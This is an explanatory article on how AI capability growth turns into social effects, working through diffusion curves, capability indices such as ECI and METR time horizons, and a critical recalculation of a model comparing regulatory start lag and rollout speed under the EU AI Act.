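# How AI capability growth turns into effects on society

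## The steps between a capable system and a social effect

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved much faster than the people and organisations around them have changed. The consulting firm McKinsey measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. By this measure, the length of tasks that AI can handle has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months (eightfold a year) since 2023. Meanwhile, in official surveys, the share of American firms that use AI has risen by a few percentage points a year.

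The two trends are compatible because a doubling time measures what systems do in tests, while a survey of firms measures what people do at work. Between the two are several steps, each controlled by different people, and any step can fail even if the one before it succeeded. Much of the argument about whether AI "is having an impact" comes from treating these steps as one.

### One system, followed through an insurance company

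One example is a system that can draft insurance assessments. After a house floods, the system receives the claim form, the photographs and the policy, and drafts the insurer's document explaining what it will pay and why.

**Capability** is what an AI system can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. If the developer runs the system on 500 old claims, and experienced assessors rate its drafts as good as their colleagues' without knowing which are which, the system has the capability even if the developer never releases it.

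The system may well stay with its developer. **Deployment** is a developer's decision to make a system available to particular users with particular functions. Our developer might fear lawsuits over wrongly refused claims and withhold the system, or sell it with the refusal function switched off. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, argues that legal, regulatory or strategic constraints can also keep far more general systems inside the company that built them for some time.

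**Adoption** is the share of people, firms or tasks that use an available system at all. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nearly a year after the first release, hardly anyone was using them. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI built GPT-5 with a switch that picks the model automatically, because having to choose a model themselves had held people back.

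**Depth of use** is how much of an adopter's work the system does and how far the adopter has reorganised that work around it. An insurer counts as an adopter whether its assessors ask the system for one paragraph a month or it has rebuilt its claims department around the system. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026, and nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly use AI in at least one business function. Outside a small group of high performers (6% of the sample), only about a quarter reported redesigning workflows around AI. Narayanan, in his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, finds a wider gap in older data: 40% of US adults were using generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, but only 0.5–3.5% of work hours involved it. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which assumes a 25% gain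 in every hour in which someone used the tool. Even with that generous assumption, shallow use adds very little to overall productivity.

**Realised impact** is a measured change in output, employment, harm, institutions or behaviour that AI caused. Depth of use does not guarantee it. Suppose every assessment in the company now starts as a machine draft, and a three-hour job takes twenty minutes. If a surveyor must still visit each flooded house, and the company has no more surveyors than before, claimants wait as long as they did. The internet is a large-scale precedent, since most knowledge work now runs through it but Narayanan judges its effect on productivity to have been small.

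Under that definition, a realised impact must be both measured and caused by the AI. If waiting times fall in a year with few storms, the insurer has to compare branches that have the system with branches that don't before it credits the AI. An impact can also occur without deep use. If a careless rollout leads the insurer to refuse a few thousand valid claims, that is a realised impact, and it can happen in the first week.

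Forecasters can go wrong by jumping from the first step to the last, as happened in radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would do better within five years. Narayanan contrasts that with projections that the profession will grow for decades. He doubts that the growth is explained by some identified ability at which radiologists still beat AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. If he is right, Hinton would have misjudged employment even if he had relied on a perfect test of every task.

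### Pressure without impact

**Social pressure** is the demand for adjustment that AI places on institutions at a given time. It can arise before the end of the sequence. For example, an insurance regulator has to start working out who is responsible for a wrongly refused claim when insurers begin asking, which may be before any of them has used the system.

Opposition to data centres, the buildings that house the chips AI runs on, is a measurable example. According to a Data Center Watch count cited by McKinsey, community opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US projects in the first quarter of 2026, as many as in all of 2025. Those projects were worth about $130 billion. In July, New York's governor signed a statewide freeze on permits for large data centres. Opponents object to electricity prices and ugly buildings. These complaints don't depend on whether local firms use AI, so adoption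 figures would not reveal them.

Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter that benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. That seems right for benefits, since a system has to be used to help anyone, but it is less certain for risks. Sarma and colleagues want safety and security measures to be tied directly to capability, because a dangerous capability can matter before it is widely used. McKinsey recounts that in April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could carry out, on test networks, multi-step attacks that would take human professionals days. Such a finding gives people who defend real networks work to do immediately, whatever the plan for releasing the model.

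### Where the distinctions come from

In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that material culture (machines, buildings, methods of production) changes first, and that the laws and customs adapted to the old conditions catch up later, causing friction in the meantime. He called this delay cultural lag. In one of his examples, factory machinery injured workers for decades before American states passed compensation laws suited to it.

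Everett Rogers, another sociologist, asked a narrower question in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), which was how a new thing spreads through a population. He found that a few venturesome people adopt it first, a majority follows as they see others do it, and holdouts come last, so the total number of adopters follows an S-shaped curve over time. Because Rogers counted adopters, his theory is a good guide to how many people use something but a poor guide to how much they use it. A farmer who sows one row of new seed counts the same as a farmer who sows every field with it.

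Narayanan and Kapoor apply Rogers's theory to AI. They begin with three stages, which Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates with an example from law: a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. Splitting diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation gives four stages. In Narayanan's slides, each stage has its own measure of progress and its own factors that slow it.

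| Stage | Example | Yardstick | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers herding onto the same ideas |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which compare people working with and without the tool | The "last mile" to a usable product; the gap between capability and reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
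| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The yardsticks are the most useful column. Even an impressive benchmark result is evidence only about the top row. The scheme has no separate step for the release decision, which comes between a finished product and its first users. It deserves its own step because a single company can make or reverse it in an afternoon. Narayanan and Kapoor also forecast that going through all the stages will take decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, but readers can use the stages without accepting the forecast.

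Sarma and colleagues use a coarser division with three stages: the capability exists, people have built it into widely used products or workflows, and society measurably changes. Separating these stages still resolves some disagreements. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, which the RAND report reviews, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap is surely an effect of wording, as Sarma and colleagues warn, but some of it may reflect a real belief that having a capability is different from using it.

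In all of these sequences, later steps also affect earlier ones. Narayanan argues that AI can no longer improve just by learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows invention, which is partly why self-driving cars took decades. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) describes a loop that includes finance. Finance pays for infrastructure, which makes capability possible. Capability makes productivity possible without guaranteeing it, and expected productivity attracts the next round of finance. In Herrera's account, governance affects every link in this loop. The framework is conceptual and Herrera does not test it on data, but it implies that investment can continue for years on the basis of expected effects that nobody has measured.

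### Two measures of capability

Two yardsticks for the first step recur in most work on the subject. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Epoch AI, a research institute, and combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score per model. The difficulty it addresses is that tests wear out: once every new model scores near 100%, a benchmark can no longer tell them apart. Epoch AI borrows a remedy from school examinations called item response theory, which compares pupils who sat different papers. Each model *m* gets a capability C and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D, and a statistical fit chooses the values that best match all the known results together. In its basic form the expected score is

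score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where s is the steepness of the benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a steep benchmark, a model slightly more capable than that scores far higher.

By convention, the ECI scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other model's score is estimated relative to those two. A score of 160 therefore doesn't mean "7% more capable" than 150, and Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number". The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5 with a 90% interval of roughly 159 to 166, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, scores 161.7 with an interval of 159 to 165, so it is unclear which should rank higher. The trend is much more certain than any single score. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first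 reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

The time horizon has a more natural unit, the time a human expert needs for a task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines it as the length of task at which an AI agent should succeed at a stated rate. METR uses over a hundred software tasks and publishes horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%. In December 2025 it put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. This means the model should succeed about half the time on software tasks like those in the test that take an expert about that long. It does not mean that the model works for five hours, or that it can be given any five-hour job. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on a new set of tasks for its Time Horizon 1.1 release, the results moved somewhat,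 though mostly within the earlier margins of error.

McKinsey describes the doubling trend as one in tasks that AI can "reliably" handle, but the trend is measured at a 50% success rate, and no insurer would call an assessor reliable who got half of all claims wrong. A long horizon on software tasks also doesn't show how well the system would handle a water-damaged ceiling and an ambiguous exclusion clause. Neither measure covers whether the developer has released the model, what a finished assessment costs, whether anyone uses it, or what happens to claimants. Narayanan gives the example that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

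### The logistic curve

The S that Rogers described has a standard equation, the logistic curve:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

A(t) is the share of adopters at time t. K is the ceiling, the share that will ever adopt. r is the speed, which sets how steeply the curve climbs, and t₀ is the midpoint, the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. The ECI formula has the same shape, with capability in place of time and a ceiling of 100%.

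Suppose that 60% of insurers (K) will eventually use the drafting system, that r is 0.8 per year, and that the midpoint falls four years after release. The share using it is then 2.4% at release, 10% after two years, 30% after four, 50% after six and 58% after eight. Growth starts at under 2 percentage points a year and peaks at the midpoint, where it equals K × r / 4, or 12 points a year. A rise of a few points a year could therefore come from a technology that spreads slowly or from the early years of one that spreads fast.

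The ceiling is just as hard to estimate early on. Suppose a second curve has the same speed, half the ceiling (30%) and a midpoint at a little over three years. It starts at 2.3% and reaches 4.6% after one year, compared with 5.0% for the original. No ordinary survey could distinguish the two at that point, but by year eight the second curve is at 29% and the original is at 58%.

### How high, or how fast

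Before anyone can connect a capability curve to a social one, they have to decide whether the pressure on society depends on the level of capability, meaning how capable systems are at a given date, or on its rate of growth. If all AI development stopped tomorrow, pressure that depends on growth would disappear immediately. If pressure depends on the level, the insurance regulator would still face every question that the drafting system raised until it had answered them.

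There is evidence both of a backlog of unused capability and of strain from the speed of new releases. McKinsey estimates that existing technology could in principle automate over half of the hours that people now work in the United States, Europe and Latin America. Working through that backlog would take years even if no new models appeared. But Sarma and colleagues describe a strain that comes purely from speed. An institution that can cope with any given system may still fail to cope with a new one each month. The *International AI Safety Report*, an annual publication, needed two extra updates in late 2025 because capabilities were advancing too fast for its yearly cycle, and four leading laboratories released major models within 25 days that November and December.

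Estimates of pressure also depend on how capability is measured. At 14 ECI points a year, scores rise from 150 to 164 and then to 178, so growth is the same every year. Over the same two years, a horizon that doubles every four months rises from 5 hours to 40 and then to 320, so growth is 35 hours in the first year and 280 in the second. Someone who assumes that pressure is proportional to growth will conclude that it is constant if they measure growth in ECI points, but eight times as great in the second year as in the first if they measure it in hours.

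## The permeability coefficient: one number for the whole translation

The simplest way to turn a capability curve into a curve of social effects is to multiply it by a single number. Taeyoon Kim, an independent researcher, does this in a January 2026 preprint that sets out the Socio-Institutional Asynchrony Model. The number, called the permeability coefficient (α), lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1, the social curve matches the technology curve with no delay, and at α = 0.5 it is half as high.

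Kim asks what happens when that pressure grows faster than the rules and practices for dealing with it, and whether a government does more good by starting earlier or by working faster once it has started. In the preprint, Kim concludes that starting earlier is worth about twice as much, but only when α is near 1. If α is 0.5, starting earlier is worth about six times as much, and if α is 0.25, working faster makes matters slightly worse.

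### Two curves and the gap between them

The technology curve S(t) is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, where t is time in years:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.386(t − 1)))

The speed, 1.386, is ln 2 / 0.5, the growth rate of something that doubles every half-year. The midpoint is one year. Social pressure is αS(t), so in this model it depends on the level the technology has reached, not on how fast the technology is growing.

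Institutional coverage I(t), the share of the needed rules and practices that is in force, follows a second logistic curve. Two numbers fix it: the start lag L, which is how long institutions wait before they begin, and the rollout duration D. Its midpoint is L + D/2:

I(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(4.394/D)(t − L − D/2)))

The constant 4.394 is ln 81. With it, the equations reproduce Kim's published percentages to the decimal, and coverage rises from 10% at time L to 90% at time L + D.

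The social burden B is the area between the two curves for as long as pressure is the higher one:

B = ∫ max(αS(t) − I(t), 0) dt, starting from t = 0

Because of the max(…, 0), a period in which coverage exceeds pressure counts as zero and cannot make up for an earlier shortfall. Burden is measured in years of full pressure with no coverage, so a burden of 1.5 could mean a year and a half with no rules, or three years with half of them missing.

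In the preprint, Kim takes L = 1.67 years and D = 2.0 years from the timetable of the European Union's AI Act. L is the twenty months from the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 to the Act's entry into force on 1 August 2024, and D is the two years from then to the Act's general date of application on 2 August 2026. Kim has no such source for the permeability coefficient, α, and sets it to about 1 without measuring it.

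| Years from the start | Technology S | Coverage I | Gap at α = 1 | Gap at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0 |

At α = 1, the gap is widest about two years in and has nearly closed by year four. Its total area, which measures the burden, is about 1.51. Kim then changes one number at a time. Starting a year earlier (L = 0.67) cuts the burden by 64.2%, to 0.54, while halving the rollout time (D = 1.0) cuts it by 30.3%, to 1.05. Kim concludes that AI governance gains more from acting early than from administering efficiently.

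Kim hedges some of this. The preprint calls the six-month doubling time an assumption, compares only the relative effectiveness of the two levers, and says the findings "suggest" its conclusion. It also describes the simulation as high-precision, with 10,001 time steps, but a finer grid makes the arithmetic more exact without improving the inputs.

### Where the factor of two comes from

Kim also derives the twofold advantage analytically. If two S-curves both climb from 0 to 1, the area between them equals the horizontal distance between their midpoints. Here that distance is L + D/2 − 1, or 1.67 years. The integral begins at t = 0, when the technology curve is already at 0.2, so it leaves out the 0.16 of area before that date. The remaining area is 1.51, the same as in the simulation.

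Cutting L by a year removes one unit of burden, which is 66% of 1.51. Cutting D by a year removes half a unit, or 33%, because D has half the weight of L in that expression. The simulated figures of 64.2% and 30.3% are slightly lower because the max(…, 0) sets the late period, when coverage is ahead, to zero.

The factor of two follows from placing the midpoint of the rollout halfway between its start and its end. It would appear for any law and any technology, as long as pressure rises to 1. If a law instead phases in slowly, with most of its duties arriving near the end, coverage might reach half only at L + 0.8D. Shortening the rollout by a year would then remove 0.8 units, and the advantage of an early start would shrink from a factor of 2 to 1.25.

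The comparison also depends on what counts as an equal effort. Kim takes one year off both L and D. If a government instead shortened each by 10%, it would gain 0.167 from L and 0.1 from D, a ratio of about 1.7. A ministry would mainly want to know how many more staff it would need, or how many more badly drafted rules it would produce, for each year saved, and the equations include neither.

### What happens when α is not 1

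If α is lowered so that society feels only half of the technology, the ranking of policies changes and the burden does not fall by half. The figures in the next table for α below 1 are new calculations from the equations above, not Kim's results, and they use L = 1.67 and D = 2.0 as before.

| α | Baseline burden | Start a year earlier | Halve the rollout | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.51 | −64% | −30% | 2.1 |
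| 0.75 | 0.90 | −71% | −22% | 3.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | −80% | −13% | 6.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | −93% | +8% | none |

Halving α cuts the burden by 68%, to 0.48, because α multiplies only the pressure curve. Pressure now levels off at 0.5, while coverage still rises to 1. Institutions therefore catch up after 2.6 years instead of 5.5, when they have built only about half of what they will eventually build, and the rest of the rollout has no effect on the burden.

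The same asymmetry changes how much institutions gain from starting earlier and from shortening the rollout. On Kim's curve, coverage reaches a quarter at L + D/4, half at L + D/2 and three quarters at L + 3D/4. Starting a year earlier brings all three points forward by a year. Shortening the rollout by a year brings the three-quarters point forward by nine months but the quarter point by only three. When the pressure is lower, institutions catch up with it earlier in the rollout, so shortening the rollout helps less.

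The odd result at α = 0.25, where a faster rollout adds 8% to the burden, is an artefact of the logistic curve. The curve never reaches zero, so it gives some coverage before the law starts, and more for a slow rollout than for a fast one. One year in, eight months before the law starts, coverage is 2.5% with the two-year rollout and 0.6% with the one-year rollout. Using a straight line that stays at 0 until L and reaches 1 at L + D removes the oddity. With that line, the ratio is still about 2.1 at α = 1 and rises to about 4 at α = 0.5, so the main finding doesn't depend on the shape of the curve, although the figure of 6 does.

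Multiplying both curves by α would make it neutral. The burden at α = 0.5 would then be 0.76, exactly half its value at α = 1, and both percentages would stay the same. That version would suit a society that needs only half the rules when it feels half the pressure. Coverage is defined as the share of *needed* rules in force, and one could argue that the need should shrink with the pressure. Kim's equations instead fix the full set of rules in advance, regardless of α. Both choices are defensible and give the same results at α = 1, but at other values they lead to different advice.

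A guess of α = 1 is somewhat reasonable if S stands for capability, since regulators and neighbours of data centres can come under pressure before anyone nearby uses the technology. But Kim presents the model as a comparison between institutional adaptation and the pace of technological diffusion. On that reading, α = 1 is much harder to defend, because only about a quarter of McKinsey's ordinary AI-using organisations had redesigned any workflows.

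### A compute trend in place of a diffusion curve

The six-month doubling time comes from research on training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building a model. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) compiled data on 123 milestone systems and estimated how fast their training compute had grown. For regular-scale models between 2010 and 2022, they found a doubling time of 5.7 months. For the largest models, which they treated as a separate group from late 2015, it was 9.9 months. That second estimate is based on only 16 systems, and they were not confident that the two groups are distinct.

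The six-month doubling time has held up for compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. But compute is an input, and on the same dashboard, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen linearly since September 2024 while compute grew fivefold each year. If capability doesn't double along with compute, there is little reason to expect social diffusion to do so.

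Kim's equation is also strange because its technology curve never doubles in six months, which is its stated rate. A logistic curve grows at close to its stated rate only while it is far below its ceiling. This one starts at 0.2, so it rises to 0.33 in the first half-year, an increase of two thirds, and its percentage growth slows after that.

The curve then reaches 90% in two years and seven months. *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms* (Perez, 2009) uses radial tyres on American cars as its example of quick adoption, and they took almost eight years to reach 90% of the market. Air conditioning in American cars took 24 years.

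The burden depends far more on the midpoint than on the doubling time. Using a doubling time of 9.9 months instead of six lowers the burden from 1.51 to 1.32, and the two reductions become 62% and 25%. Moving the midpoint from one year to two, with everything else unchanged, lowers the burden from 1.51 to 0.65. The preprint gives no reason for its one-year midpoint, which implies that half of AI's total effect on society had happened within a year of the starting date.

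Using an actual adoption curve makes an even bigger difference. The insurers imagined in the previous section adopted their drafting system at a speed of 0.8 a year with a midpoint of four years. With those values in S and α kept at 1, the burden is 0.09, and the law is ahead of the technology from about the end of year two. Because the insurers are invented, this result is not evidence that the EU regulated in good time, but it does show that a single unexplained parameter can turn a serious shortfall into almost none.

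The fixed ceiling is a separate problem. If time is counted from ChatGPT's release, S stood at 0.98 in October 2026, which left the technology almost nothing more to do. Epoch AI's index shows no levelling off. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a framework for measuring how far companies have got with AI, calls this mistake "low ceiling bias". Each wave of technology creates capabilities that raise the ceiling, which a single logistic curve with a fixed maximum cannot represent. The framework instead uses three successive curves, for older machine learning, for generative and agentic AI, and for autonomous systems. In Kim's model, a second wave would reopen the gap just as the first set of rules neared completion, and the burden would not settle at 1.51 or any other number while new waves kept coming.

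Kim borrows the historical setting from the economist Carlota Perez, who divides each technological revolution into an installation period of experiment and speculation and a deployment period in which institutions adjust. Each period lasts 20 to 30 years, according to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary. Kim places AI at the peak of an installation period, but Perez's *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024) treats it as a late development within the computing revolution that began in the 1970s, comparable to the arrival of plastics halfway through the age of mass production.

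That disagreement doesn't affect the equations, which rely only on her claim that institutions adjust after technologies do. Her time scale is harder to reconcile with Kim's. She writes that public institutions have typically been 20 to 30 years behind firms in adopting new ways of organising, while Kim's institutions complete 90% of their adjustment in 3.67 years. Part of the difference is that passing a law is much quicker than changing how a ministry works. Kim's coverage is supposed to include both rules and practices, but the dates come from the law alone.

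### Law and technology on one scale

To subtract I from S, Kim has to put them in the same unit. Both run from 0 to 1, but 0.5 on the S curve is half of a technology's eventual spread, while 0.5 on the I curve is half of a list of rules. In the model, these cancel out exactly. But half the rules might remove most of the burden if the early ones deal with the worst problems, or hardly any of it if the early ones are definitions and reporting forms.

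*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about AI in robots and other machines, splits the lag into three parts instead of using a common scale. The observational lag is the delay before authorities learn what is happening, the institutional lag is the delay before they respond, and the distributive lag is the delay before gains and losses even out between people. The proposed indicators include reporting latency, institutional response time, distributional adjustment time and coverage. An official could calculate the first two from dates. The split leaves no single total for ranking policies, and the article says that the indicators still have to be tested in pilots in particular sectors.

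Another difficulty is that Kim's institutions follow a fixed timetable, so I(t) would stay the same even if AI spread twice as fast. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* instead treats accountability as an elasticity, the percentage by which oversight grows when the use of AI grows by 1%. It examines what would happen to review, investigation and correction if an institution used a system a hundred times as much. With an elasticity of 0.5, an invented value, oversight would grow tenfold and each reviewer would be responsible for ten times as many decisions. On this view the lag widens whenever use expands, so oversight can fall behind even when the law is fully in force.

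### Rerunning the model after the EU's postponement

Kim set D at two years because the AI Act's main provisions were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products (Council of the EU, 2026). Counted from the Act's entry into force, these dates give D = 3.34 and D = 4.0.

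With α = 1 and L unchanged, the burden rises by 45% for the first date, from 1.51 to about 2.2, and by 67% for the second, to about 2.5. With α = 0.5, it rises by 23% for the first date, from 0.48 to 0.59, and by 36% for the second, to 0.65. These are again new calculations, and they probably exaggerate the effect of the second date, because the Act's original deadline for systems built into products was already August 2027. Measured against that deadline (D = 3.0, burden about 2.0), the delay raises the burden by a quarter.

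The EU postponed only part of the Act, so the larger figures don't describe all of it. The Act's general date of application did not change, its original prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and the amendment adds new ones from December 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause. If the stand-alone high-risk duties made up half of the needed coverage and the other half kept to the old timetable, the burden would be about 1.85. Nobody has worked out the real share, and it can't be calculated from the model.

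Stretching D understates the effect of the delay on the postponed duties. In the model, a longer rollout means that coverage still rises gradually but more slowly, so a delay of 1.34 years adds about 0.68 to the burden. But a legal duty that applies from 2 December 2027 has no force before then, so for that duty alone, pressure goes unmet for nearly 1.34 years longer.

The reasons for the delay also bear on Kim's comparison. According to the amending text, technical standards were late and so was the establishment of national authorities. Europe had started early by international standards, but the rollout stretched because the bodies that had to carry it out weren't ready. L and D are independent in the equations, but in practice an earlier start may lengthen the rollout. If each year taken off L added a year to D, half of the gain would be lost.

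### What the equations are good for

Even without its figures, the model has some use in laying out an argument. Someone who complains that regulation can't keep up has to state how high the pressure is, when the rules began and how long they take to arrive, and a critic can then dispute each number separately. The model also separates two policies that people often conflate in debates: hiring more inspectors, which changes D, and drafting a law sooner, which changes L. In the model, their relative value depends on α, so a government that has to choose between them can see that α is worth measuring first.

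The model includes no reason to wait. The burden always falls as L falls, and with L = 0 it would be 0.07, a reduction of 95%. Taken literally, the model implies that the EU should have begun its rollout on the day ChatGPT came out. Kim appeals to the Collingridge dilemma, which *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) describes as follows: early regulators cannot foresee the harms, and late ones find the technology too entrenched to change easily. But the equations only account for the problem of regulating late. They give a rule written in 2022 as much coverage as one written in 2025, however badly it fits the systems that people came to use.

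*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh, 2026) models regulation that acts on the technology curve, which no policy can change in Kim's model. A firm can learn about a technology's dangers by scaling it up or by letting time pass at a fixed scale. Scaling up risks spreading a harm that can't be undone, and waiting delays the benefits. Koh finds that when the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or what it wants, limiting how fast the firm may scale up gives the best worst-case outcome. Lawmakers in Kim's model can only raise I to meet S. Slowing the deployment of a risky system would also reduce the burden, and lawmakers might learn what rules to write while they waited.

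The coefficient lets the argument account for friction. Since αS is a logistic curve with a ceiling of α, other models contain the same idea under different names. *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)* (2026), for example, caps the autonomy of AI systems at a ceiling of at most 1, and attributes the ceiling to regulatory, ethical, safety and institutional constraints. (It uses α for the speed of growth instead.) If regulation is one of the things that lower α, however, Kim's equations count it twice, once because a lower α reduces the pressure and again in the coverage that offsets the pressure. They would then make a country with strict rules look safer than it is.

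Much of the friction around AI is delay, which α cannot represent. Suppose all hospitals eventually adopt a diagnostic system, but do so five years after its release. The midpoint should then move five years later, and the ceiling should stay at 1. Setting α to 0.5 instead keeps the original timing and permanently removes half of the effect.

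## Adoption over time: delay, ceiling and depth of use

To represent delay, a model needs a factor that is near zero in the early years and high later on. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, builds such a factor into a stress test of the economy, which explores how badly things could go and is not a forecast:

s_eff(t) = d(t) · s(t)

Here s(t) is the share of all tasks that AI could technically do at time t, and d(t) is the fraction of those tasks that firms have handed over to it. Their product, s_eff, is the effective automation rate.

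In the model, every task has a capability threshold, which is higher where people are better at the task, and s is the share of tasks whose threshold AI has passed. A big improvement in AI capability raises s only slightly if few tasks have thresholds in the range it crosses. Chen assumes that s will level off between 0.40 and 0.80, because some tasks require hands or social judgement, or must by law be done by a person.

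Adoption sets d, which follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 0.80 and a speed of 2.0 a year. If s levels off at 0.60, the middle of Chen's range, AI ends up doing 48% of all tasks (0.80 × 0.60).

Suppose AI can do 30% of tasks at the start, and this share rises by five percentage points a year until it reaches 60%. Chen's table of parameters has no midpoint for the adoption curve, so the calculation below uses two different values.

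| Year | Tasks AI could do (s) | Fraction handed over (d), midpoint in year 3 | Tasks AI does, midpoint in year 3 | Tasks AI does, midpoint in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 45% | 40% | 18% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 50% | 70% | 35% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 55% | 79% | 43% | 22% |
| 6 | 60% | 80% | 48% | 42% |

The fraction d plays the same role as α in Kim's model, but it rises from almost zero to 0.8 in six years, so any constant would be too high at first and too low later. Between years 3 and 4, s grows by 11% and d by 76%, so someone tracking only benchmarks would miss most of that year's change. In year 4, the two midpoints give results that differ more than sevenfold, so the answer depends heavily on a parameter with no published value.

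The adoption speed also has little support, since Chen gives its source only as "enterprise adoption lag". At a speed of 2.0 a year, adoption goes from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in 2.2 years.

### Hybrid corn and the Bass equation

In *Hybrid Corn: An Exploration in the Economics of Technological Change* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches studied how hybrid corn spread across the United States. Hybrid seed gave higher yields, but farmers in Alabama planted it years later than farmers in Iowa. For each area, Griliches fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed and described the curve with three numbers. The origin is the date when the share reached a tenth of its eventual level, the slope is how fast it rose from there, and the ceiling is where it levelled off.

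He then looked for the causes of each number separately. A hybrid bred for Iowa did badly in Alabama, so breeders had to develop new seed for each area, and they started where they expected to sell most. The origin therefore depended mainly on suppliers, while the slope and the ceiling depended mainly on how much farmers stood to gain. Iowa's farmers were among the fastest, yet they took roughly four years to go from 10% to 90% adoption, even though they only had to buy different seed. The firms in Chen's model automate their work in about half that time.

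Suppliers also affect the starting point of AI's spread. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, estimated how many people speak a language covered by at least one ready-to-use conversational model. This number rose quickly between 2020 and 2024, without the slow first phase of mobile phones and personal computers. They fitted a Gompertz curve, an S-curve whose two halves need not be symmetrical. If the curve has its usual form, their values put the starting point at about 40% of the ceiling. It starts so high because developers train one model in hundreds of languages at once, so a single release can add millions of speakers. But people can count as covered without having used the model, and the count doesn't depend on how well the model handles their language.

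A logistic curve can't describe a start like this, because in a logistic curve new adopters appear in proportion to existing ones. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass added a second route. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The coefficient of innovation, p, covers people who adopt regardless of what others do, perhaps because of an advertisement or an order from their employer. The coefficient of imitation, q, covers people who adopt because others have, so it counts for more as F rises. The last bracket is the share left to adopt. If p is zero, the equation becomes a logistic curve with growth rate q. Adoption is fastest at the start and slows from then on if q is zero.

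With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, typical values for consumer goods, adoption is fastest a little over six years after launch. Raising p to 0.10 shortens this to less than three years. A developer can raise p by changing a default setting, as OpenAI did with GPT-5's automatic model selection.

### When the technology keeps improving

Griliches and Bass described the spread of an innovation that does not change. AI keeps changing, and Chen's product handles this badly because d applies equally to every task AI could do, however new the ability. If a new model in year 6 of the example can do another 10% of tasks, then under the formula eight of those ten percentage points are in use the same day, before any firm has tried the model.

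One repair is to give each new batch of tasks an adoption curve of its own:

s_eff(t) = Σ Δsᵢ · d(t − τᵢ)

where Δsᵢ is the size of batch i and τᵢ is the date when AI became able to do it. With Chen's curve and a midpoint of three years, the new batch adds almost nothing at first, four points after three years and nearly eight after five. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since a firm that already has the software can take up an upgrade sooner than a newcomer can.

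*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* adds up its three curves in a similar way to score each company from 0 to 10. The curves have the following values.

| Wave | Ceiling (points) | Speed (per month) | Midpoint (month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older machine learning and automation | 4.0 | 0.38 | 18 |
| Generative and agentic AI | 3.5 | 0.42 | 36 |
| Autonomous AI | 2.5 | 0.32 | 60 |

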